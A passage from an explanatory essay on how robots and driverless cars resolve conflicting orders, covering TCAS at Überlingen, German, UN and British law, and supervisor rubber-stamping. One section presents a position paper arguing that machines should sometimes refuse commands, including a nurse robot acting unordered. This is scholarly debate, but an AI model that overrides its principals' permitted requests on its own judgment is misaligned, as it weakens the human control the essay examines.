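where u_A is the operator's command, u_B is the supervisor's and w is the operator's weight. The solution is the weighted average of the two commands, so equal weights send the robot straight at the pillar again. The operator would need a weight of about 0.68 for the combined command to clear the pillar without the filter's help.

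As with slack variables, a penalty proportional to the distance instead of its square would turn the weights into a fixed priority.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the weights are equal, the operator wants to drift left at 0.4 metres per second, and the supervisor wants to go straight. If the operator asks for 0.4, the average is 0.2, but asking for 0.8 makes it 0.4. If the supervisor notices and pushes the other way, both joysticks soon reach their limits.

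Weights are more useful when the quantities can be traded off against each other. Two people who want a room at 20 and 22 degrees may both accept 21. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot also used weights, but they applied to the harm from breaking each rule, whereas averaging two steering commands does not account for where the resulting course leads.

### Asking and refusing

Asking for confirmation makes sense when the machine can wait safely. At full speed, the robot at the pillar has about 1.6 seconds before the gap shrinks to 0.41 metres, the smallest at which it can still turn and clear the pillar under either command. It should therefore slow down as soon as the commands diverge. Asking may also not resolve the conflict, because the two people can repeat their orders, so the controller still needs a rule about whose answer counts. Answers can also come late, as Waymo's backlog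 during the San Francisco power cut showed.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should sometimes refuse a command, provided that it gives reasons and people can override at least some refusals. In their scheme, the machine checks whether a request is feasible, safe, permissible under laws and social norms, and efficient. It does this only when something about the request calls for it, because questioning every command would slow the work. A person who overrides a refusal must show that they are authorized and must accept liability.

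| Reason for the refusal | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Damage to the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The task is inefficient | In an emergency |

The third row exists because bystanders cannot consent to a risk the user chooses for them. It matters most when there are several principals, because it stops one person from using an override in a way that harms another.

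In one example, a patient asks a nurse robot for water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest and no other robot is close. The robot refuses the water request and attends to the second patient, although nobody ordered it to. A filter that only prevented collisions would have let the robot bring the water. To choose correctly, the robot needs a ranking of its responsibilities toward different people.

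Slavkovik and colleagues argue for the scheme in a position paper but do not test it. Under their table, users can override refusals made for their own safety, which conflicts with another of their examples. In that example, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross while a car is running the red light. They write that the person should have no power to override the robot's refusal, because obeying would cause serious harm. This exception could depend on whether the person understands the danger, but the machine would then have to judge that too.

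### Opposite orders over Überlingen

In the worst documented case of contradictory orders, one order came from a person and the other from a device. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying toward the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, at about 36,000 feet (11,000 metres). Both had TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which warns crews about nearby aircraft and, if necessary, issues orders to climb or descend, called resolution advisories.

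*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2025 review, describes how TCAS chooses an advisory in two steps. The system first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives the greater vertical separation. It then projects the result of each advisory in that direction. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

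BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews about nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller begins ordering the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilot begins to descend |
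| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot questioned the descent, but the captain replied that the air traffic controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board both planes.

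The controller's order to descend made sense if the Boeing stayed level, as he expected, but its TCAS had instructed it to descend, which fit the order to climb. The Tupolev could also have stayed level, because at the rate of descent that TCAS first requested, the Boeing would have passed about 700 feet below it. The Tupolev crew's mistake was to follow an order from a controller who did not know what the Boeing was doing.

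A constraint such as "keep clear of the other aircraft" could not have resolved the conflict by itself, because whether a descent was safe depended on which order the other crew followed. Both crews needed the same rule about which order took priority. The BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU also blamed the air navigation company for tolerating a practice in which one controller worked alone at night while the other rested.

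In October 2002, BFU recommended that the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, require pilots to follow an advisory whatever the controller had ordered before, during or after it, unless following it was too dangerous. In 2004, BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. Pilots must now follow advisories immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) from FOCA, the Swiss civil aviation office.

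This priority is fixed but narrow. TCAS advisories cover only vertical motion. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a testbed for detecting conflicts between aircraft, notes that TCAS does not issue advisories at low altitude. The airline association IATA tells pilots to inform the controller of any deviation and to return to their last assigned level once the conflict is over. The controller therefore keeps authority over the rest of the flight. TCAS takes precedence for a few seconds because it coordinates both aircraft.

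### How often pilots follow the rule

Pilots have not complied reliably despite a clear rule. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, used two methods to examine 1,176 advisories from 12 months of radar data over the busiest part of Europe.

Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. Method B takes into account the aircraft's vertical speed when the advisory began. Suppose a crew is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS orders a climb at 1,500. With a five-second reaction time and normal acceleration, the aircraft could be climbing at only about 450 feet per minute after eight seconds. Method B subtracts a tolerance of 300 and counts anything above about 150 as compliance, while Method A would require roughly 1,200.

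| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly after 8 seconds | 37.9% | 55.0% |
| Followed correctly after 12 seconds | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak, after 8 seconds | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Right direction but too weak, after 12 seconds | Not measured | 28.4% |

Correct compliance with orders to climb or descend, as opposed to levelling off, never exceeded 33 percent under either method. But most pilots do not appear to have rejected the orders, since by Method B at least 86 percent of crews were changing their vertical speed in the right direction after eight seconds.

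The choice of method affects the figures even more for crews that did the opposite of what TCAS ordered. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) warned that 34 percent of responses went the wrong way, a figure from an earlier edition of the EUROCONTROL study. Under Method B, only around 5 percent of responses to climb and descend orders were opposite, and Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many.

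Radar data cannot show why a crew did not follow an advisory. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports from a survey of 3,800 pilots that crews did not follow 15 percent of advisories, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. *TCAS RA Survey* instead reports that 15 percent of pilots who had received advisories had been involved in not following one, so the rate per advisory is uncertain. Still, pilots' own judgement seems to conflict with TCAS more often than controllers' instructions do.

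Conflicts between TCAS and air traffic controllers still occur. A post by Squawk7777 (2013) on a pilots' forum reproduces an account of a Swiss investigation into a near-collision close to Bern in 2011. One crew first followed TCAS but then obeyed air traffic control, and the aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

An automatic controller would remove this weakness by applying the priority every time. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents autopilot and flight-director functions as a way to improve responses. However, a controller that always follows TCAS would also follow wrong advisories, so it would need to detect the rare cases in which BFU's exception for dangerous manoeuvres applies.

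### Police directions and traffic rules

An arbiter in front of the filter is enough when the principals disagree only about the nominal command. Police directions are harder to handle, because an officer may order a car to do something its constraints forbid. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, instructions from officials directing traffic take precedence over signs, signals, road markings and traffic rules. If an officer waves an automated car through a red light, a filter with a hard constraint against crossing on red would stop the car from obeying a lawful order.

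The designer therefore has to write the officer's authority into the rule itself:

G (red → (wait ∨ waved through))

The car must wait at a red light unless an authorized official is waving it through. The rule against collisions has no such exception, so if a pedestrian is still crossing, the car should stay where it is, whatever the official signals. In a ranked list of rules, obeying the official would come below avoiding collisions and above obeying the light.

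A passenger's order does not have the same force as an officer's. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a robot taxi whose passenger demands an illegal U-turn. They would let the passenger override the taxi's refusal after accepting liability, for instance to reach a hospital. If an officer orders the same U-turn, it is legal, so no override is needed. The car has to treat identical requests differently depending on who makes them, which a filter with only safety constraints cannot do.

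The car also has to recognize the officer. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who gesture near a road is an official directing traffic, and that the car's classifier is right 99 percent of the time for both officials and others. Only about 9 percent of the people it identifies as officials would be officials. Checking for uniforms, patrol cars and traffic cones would improve these odds, but someone could imitate them.

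The harm from obeying an impostor depends on the gesture. Stopping usually loses the car some time, though it may block traffic or expose passengers to a robber. If the impostor waves the car through a red light, the car has only its collision constraint to prevent a crash. A designer could reasonably let the car stop for almost anyone but require stronger evidence before it breaks a traffic rule.

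Electronic orders avoid the recognition problem because the company can verify the sender. A California law passed in 2024 lets emergency officials send robotaxi companies a message marking an area as closed, and from July 2026 companies must direct their cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The officials' authority is limited by place and purpose. But two minutes is too long for an officer standing in front of a car, who has to rely on gestures, voice or a call to the company's staff.

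## Who should decide which rule yields, and when

Under a long-standing treaty, a police officer's signal outranks a red light, but most conflicts between driving rules have no such ranking. If a broken-down lorry blocks one lane of a German road with a solid centre line, someone has to decide whether a driverless car may cross the line. They can decide before the car goes into service, by ranking the rules in its software or in law, or while the car is waiting behind the lorry.

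### The candidates and their arguments

| Who decides | When | Best argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Before deployment | Understands how each rank or weight changes the car's behaviour | Can settle a public question by accident, in a number nobody else reads |
| Manufacturer | Before deployment | Has data from the whole fleet and pays for defects | Earns more from cars that keep moving |
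| Operator of the service | At either moment | Knows the streets, the weather and the passengers | May choose differently from a competitor on the same street |
| Remote supervisor | In the situation | Can judge the actual scene | Sees it only through the car's sensors |
| Regulator | Before deployment | Can hold all manufacturers to one standard and revise it after accidents | Depends on manufacturers for information |
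| Legislature | Before deployment | Debates in public and answers to voters | Works slowly and cannot foresee every case |
| Public | Before deployment | Bears the risk | May not agree on an order |

Some conflicts happen too fast for a person to resolve as they occur, so the decision has to be made beforehand. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, and ten seconds is not long for a remote supervisor to make sense of an unfamiliar scene on video. The Cruise car had less than a second to react to the pedestrian.

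Deciding the priorities beforehand also means that cars with the same software do the same thing in the same situation, whereas two supervisors might choose differently. Other road users can then learn what to expect. But a mistaken priority affects every car in the fleet at once.

A written ranking of the rules also improves accountability, because it has an author and a date, and a regulator can test it in thousands of simulated situations before it affects anyone. Investigators can examine a supervisor's decision only after the event.

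The main argument for deciding on the spot is that nobody can list all the conflicts in advance. Halder and colleagues mention an exception that lets a car use a bicycle lane to avoid a crash. Such an exception needs its own conditions, such as an empty bicycle lane, and may conflict with other exceptions. The 12 rules in their traffic experiments form 66 pairs and 4,083 combinations of two or more.

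People on the spot may also know something the designers did not. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a medical robot that refuses a risky approach the surgeon considers necessary.

Finally, deciding on the spot can be more legitimate than ranking the rules in advance. Human drivers have always had to judge whether an emergency justifies breaking a rule, and they answer for that judgement to the people it affects. An engineer who ranked the rules two years earlier did not consider those people's situation.

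Halder and colleagues combine the two approaches. They rank the rules in advance but want a person or a checking system to approve each violation. German law divides the decision in a similar way.

### Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act took effect on 28 July 2021 and added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), it allows vehicles to drive themselves in approved areas if a technical supervisor can switch them off or enable manoeuvres from outside. The supervisor does not steer, and the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explicitly rules out remote driving.

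Subsection 2 lists what the car's equipment must be able to do. Its main clauses on conflicts correspond closely to the parts of a safety controller:

| Clause | What the car must do | Counterpart in a controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Obey the traffic rules | Constraint that the car cannot relax by itself |
| 2(b) | Put human life first if some harm is unavoidable | Top of a ranking |
| 2(c) | Give no weight to personal traits if it must endanger one person or another | Limit on the weights |
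| 3 | Go to a minimal risk condition if driving on would break traffic law | Fallback policy |
| 4 | Propose manoeuvres to the supervisor and send data for judging them | Relaxation that needs approval |
| 5 | Refuse a supervisor's manoeuvre that would endanger people, and go to a minimal risk condition | Hard constraint on a command |
| 8 | Let the supervisor or a passenger switch it off at any time, and go to a minimal risk condition | Command that the car always obeys |

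In simplified form, the car may carry out a manoeuvre m only if

¬endangers(m) ∧ (lawful(m) ∨ released(m))

The manoeuvre must not endanger people, and it must be either lawful or released by the supervisor. The supervisor can therefore permit the car to break a traffic rule but not to endanger people. If no manoeuvre meets both conditions, the car stops and waits.

The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) gives several examples in its official reasons for the law. A traffic light may be stuck on red, or a crashed vehicle may block every way past except the oncoming lane. A car might also drive on slowly to the next lay-by, where its passengers can get out, instead of stopping on the hard shoulder. In each case the supervisor assesses the manoeuvre, and the car performs it by itself after the release.

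According to the reasons, such a manoeuvre would break a rule in the abstract, but the supervisor releases it as permissible in the specific situation. On this reading, the supervisor judges that the rule does not apply in that situation, rather than authorizing an offence. If that judgement is wrong, the mistake is the supervisor's as well as the software's.

Parliament made this judgement more demanding than it was in the government's bill, which required the supervisor to release a manoeuvre as soon as the car proposed one and the data allowed an assessment. The final version, in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), also requires the supervisor to assess the manoeuvre and release it only if it does not endanger road safety.

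Parliament also rewrote the definition of a minimal risk condition. The car must stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights, to give the greatest possible safety to its passengers, other road users and third parties. The government's bill had left out the passengers. Parliament's definition is stricter than the engineering one Koopman criticized, because it includes safety.

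A later reform left these clauses in place. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) changes section 1e only to accept a European or comparable type approval in place of the German operating permit. The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 March 2026 with amendments that do not affect section 1e, according to the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026).

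German law also prevents some conflicts by limiting where a car may operate. The authority should not approve a place as part of a car's operating area if the car cannot obey the traffic rules there. The official reasons mention level crossings without barriers as places that might have to be left out. This resembles the first view, which shrinks the region where a machine may operate until no conflict remains, except that a public authority draws the boundary.

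### What the German clauses leave open

The Act ranks human life above other interests, such as property, but it does not rank the traffic rules among themselves. This leaves much of that ranking to the manufacturer. If the car can pass the lorry either by crossing the solid line or by leaving too small a gap, the manufacturer's software determines which of these the car proposes, and the supervisor can only choose among the proposals or suggest something else.

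This gap is partly deliberate. According to the official reasons, any list of specific dilemmas would be incomplete, so a general rule gives programmers a better framework. The ban on weighing personal traits follows a recommendation by a German ethics commission and rests on constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. The clause does not settle whether a car may endanger one person to save five, because the number of people is not a personal trait.

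The Act also relies heavily on the minimal risk condition. The car enters this state when it cannot continue without breaking the law, when it refuses a supervisor's manoeuvre, when someone switches it off and when it loses its radio connection. But stopping can be a hazard, as Waymo's stalled cars showed. The definition requires the car to take account of the traffic situation, but if every available stopping place endangers someone, no clause covers the case and the car has only the general duty to reduce harm and put life first.

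### The United Nations and British rules

The United Nations approach leaves more of the decision to the manufacturer. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, using a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and a safety management system.

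The forum adopted two instruments, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The proposal for the second, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires simulations, tests on tracks and real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. Monitoring can uncover conflicts between rules that nobody anticipated during design.

The best argument for a safety case is that the company that knows the software best has to justify it. But two manufacturers could rank the rules in opposite orders, and an authority could accept both justifications. Other road users would then face cars that behave differently at the same junction. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents preventing fragmented national approaches as a main benefit, but manufacturers that follow common procedures could still rank the rules differently.

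Late in the drafting, a May 2026 proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, changed the rules on fallbacks by replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The new term is more modest because it implies only that stopping reduces the risk, not that it minimises it.

The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and they have six months to object. A state can also choose not to apply it. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

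Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an automated vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally", as Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains. The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. The transport minister will use the principles when deciding whether to authorize a vehicle.

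The Act defines driving "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction, which works like the threshold δ of a probabilistic shield. This British test depends on how often violations are likely to occur, whereas the German clause requires the car to stop before each foreseeable violation. At a light stuck on red, a German car has to wait for its supervisor, but a British car's software could in principle let it proceed with care if the minister accepted that a careful and competent driver would do the same.

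The principles themselves are still a draft. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* counts ten of them, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, groups them under five themes:

- vehicle control
- anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards
- obeying traffic rules
- interacting with other road users
- adapting to road conditions

The themes are listed but not ranked, so when obeying a traffic rule would obstruct another road user, the decision has to rest on the standard of the careful and competent driver. People can disagree about what such a driver would do.

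| | Germany | UN Regulation | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 2021 | Adopted, not yet in force | Act passed, safety principles in draft |
| Main test | Requirements listed in the Act | No unreasonable risk | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver |
| Who sets most priorities | Manufacturer, below a few set by parliament | Manufacturer, in a safety case | Manufacturer, judged by the minister |

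The British process involves the public most directly of the three. The government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) invited anyone to comment on the draft, with or without technical expertise. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

### Do people agree on an order?

Public consultation can produce a ranking of the rules only if people's preferences are consistent with one. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) studied this in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They prepared several ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenarios and asked people which of two they preferred. They also scored each way of driving by how much it violated 14 rules written by experts.

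Trained models could predict the preferences with high accuracy from the 14 scores alone. A rulebook the team had written without looking at the answers was not much less accurate than these models, and it was easier to understand. The answers also revealed possible improvements to the rulebook.

This is encouraging for rankings, but it doesn't show that people agree with one another. A model can correctly predict the majority's choice even if 40 percent of people reject that choice every time. The participants also judged the drives from outside, with nothing at stake as passengers or pedestrians. The study came from Motional, the successor to nuTonomy, which had developed rulebooks for its own cars.

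Majority votes may not even produce an order. Suppose three residents agree that avoiding collisions comes first but rank the next three rules differently:

| | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | Keep a safe gap | Stay in the lane | Make progress |
| Resident B | Stay in the lane | Make progress | Keep a safe gap |
| Resident C | Make progress | Keep a safe gap | Stay in the lane |

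Two of the three residents rank the gap above the lane, two rank the lane above progress, and two rank progress above the gap. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each resident has a clear ranking.

Public preferences can also clash with principles that a legislature wants to protect. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues asked volunteers in 233 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and collected about 40 million answers. Overall, the volunteers strongly preferred sparing the young over the old, though this preference was weaker in some parts of the world. German law forbids this choice. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but even a perfect survey would not settle whether a majority should be able to lower the value of an older person's life.

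The British government has also tried deliberative research, a slower method that gives people time to learn about and discuss a subject. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* used it to explore how people see the "careful and competent" standard. The method suits a question that most people have never considered, but the study concerns the overall standard, not the order of priority among particular rules.

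### Does the supervisor have enough time?

German law mostly avoids the problem of time by leaving the supervisor only decisions that can wait. The car has to request a release with enough time in reserve, and according to the law's official reasons, it should be standing safely by then. It must handle short-lived disturbances alone. For example, the supervisor decides how the car gets past the lorry, but if a child runs out from behind it, the car follows rules fixed in advance.

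Time is limited even when the car is stationary. The supervisor does not have to watch the car constantly, so a request may concern a completely unfamiliar scene. The law also allows one person to supervise several vehicles if they can still fulfil all their duties.

The number of vehicles one supervisor can handle depends on how often they send requests. Suppose each car sends one every two hours on average, at random times, and a review takes about a minute but varies widely. With 30 cars, a request waits about 20 seconds on average before the supervisor gets to it. The average wait rises to one minute with 60 cars and five minutes with 100, even though the supervisor of 100 cars is idle a sixth of the time.

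These figures do not cover a surge of requests like the one Waymo's staff faced during the San Francisco power cut. If the mobile network also fails, no release can reach the cars. According to the official reasons, the cars therefore need redundant radio links. If all the links fail, the cars must go to a minimal risk condition.

### When approval becomes routine

A long queue also puts pressure on the supervisor to approve quickly. Suppose one proposal in 200 is dangerous, or 50 in 10,000. A supervisor who has just approved 150 good ones has good reason to expect the next to be good. Of the 50 dangerous proposals, an attentive supervisor who catches 90 percent approves 5, while one who has stopped looking closely and catches 20 percent approves 40.

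The car's duty to refuse dangerous manoeuvres does little to correct this. It protects people from a dangerous manoeuvre suggested by a supervisor, but if the car proposed the manoeuvre, its software has already classified it as safe. The supervisor is then the only independent check, and is only partly independent because they rely on data from the car. If the sensors have missed a person lying in the road, the supervisor may miss that person too.

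Routine approval also blurs responsibility. The log records a human decision, even though the outcome would have been the same without the human. In Germany, the vehicle's registered keeper, usually a company, must insure the supervisor against liability and is generally liable for the supervisor's fault, so an injured person can claim compensation from the keeper. But if investigators conclude that a supervisor pressed the wrong button, they might not ask why the software proposed the manoeuvre.

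Britain places more of the responsibility on the company behind the technology. Each authorized vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", which must ensure that the vehicle keeps passing the self-driving test. A person sitting in the car as its "user-in-charge" is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself. This arrangement gives the company a reason to examine its own proposals, but it also gives the person in the car less reason to pay attention.

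Slavkovik and colleagues would make anyone who overrides a refusal accept liability. For overrides on legal or ethical grounds, they also want a structured dialogue in which the person responds to the machine's reasons. This could help people decide carefully when overrides are rare. But a supervisor who has to accept liability 100 times a day would probably start clicking through the dialogue without thinking, and an employee on an ordinary wage could not pay for a serious injury.

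The company can check its records to see whether approval has become automatic. If one proposal in 200 is dangerous, a careful supervisor should refuse about five in 1,000. The chance that 1,000 proposals include no dangerous ones is below 1 percent, so a supervisor who approves all of them has almost certainly approved at least one that is dangerous. The company could also mix in recorded scenes with a known danger and count how many the supervisor catches.

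The German Act requires keepers to store the number and times of releases and the commands sent to the vehicle. It does not list refusals separately, or the time a supervisor spent on each decision, though both would help detect routine approval. People with a legal claim after an accident can request the stored data from the keeper.

Where supervisors routinely approve a manoeuvre because it really is harmless, the decision can be made earlier. If they have let 3,000 cars pass stationary vehicles without harm, the risk is probably below one in 1,000 per manoeuvre. If that is low enough given how serious the harm could be, a regulator could write the exception into the traffic rules. Britain has long had such an exception for human drivers, who may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe.

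Responsibility then passes from the supervisor to whoever wrote the exception. Waymo itself reduced its cars' need for confirmation after the power cut. A company can act faster than a regulator, but it also profits when its cars stop less often. That is a reason for someone else to check which stops it removes.
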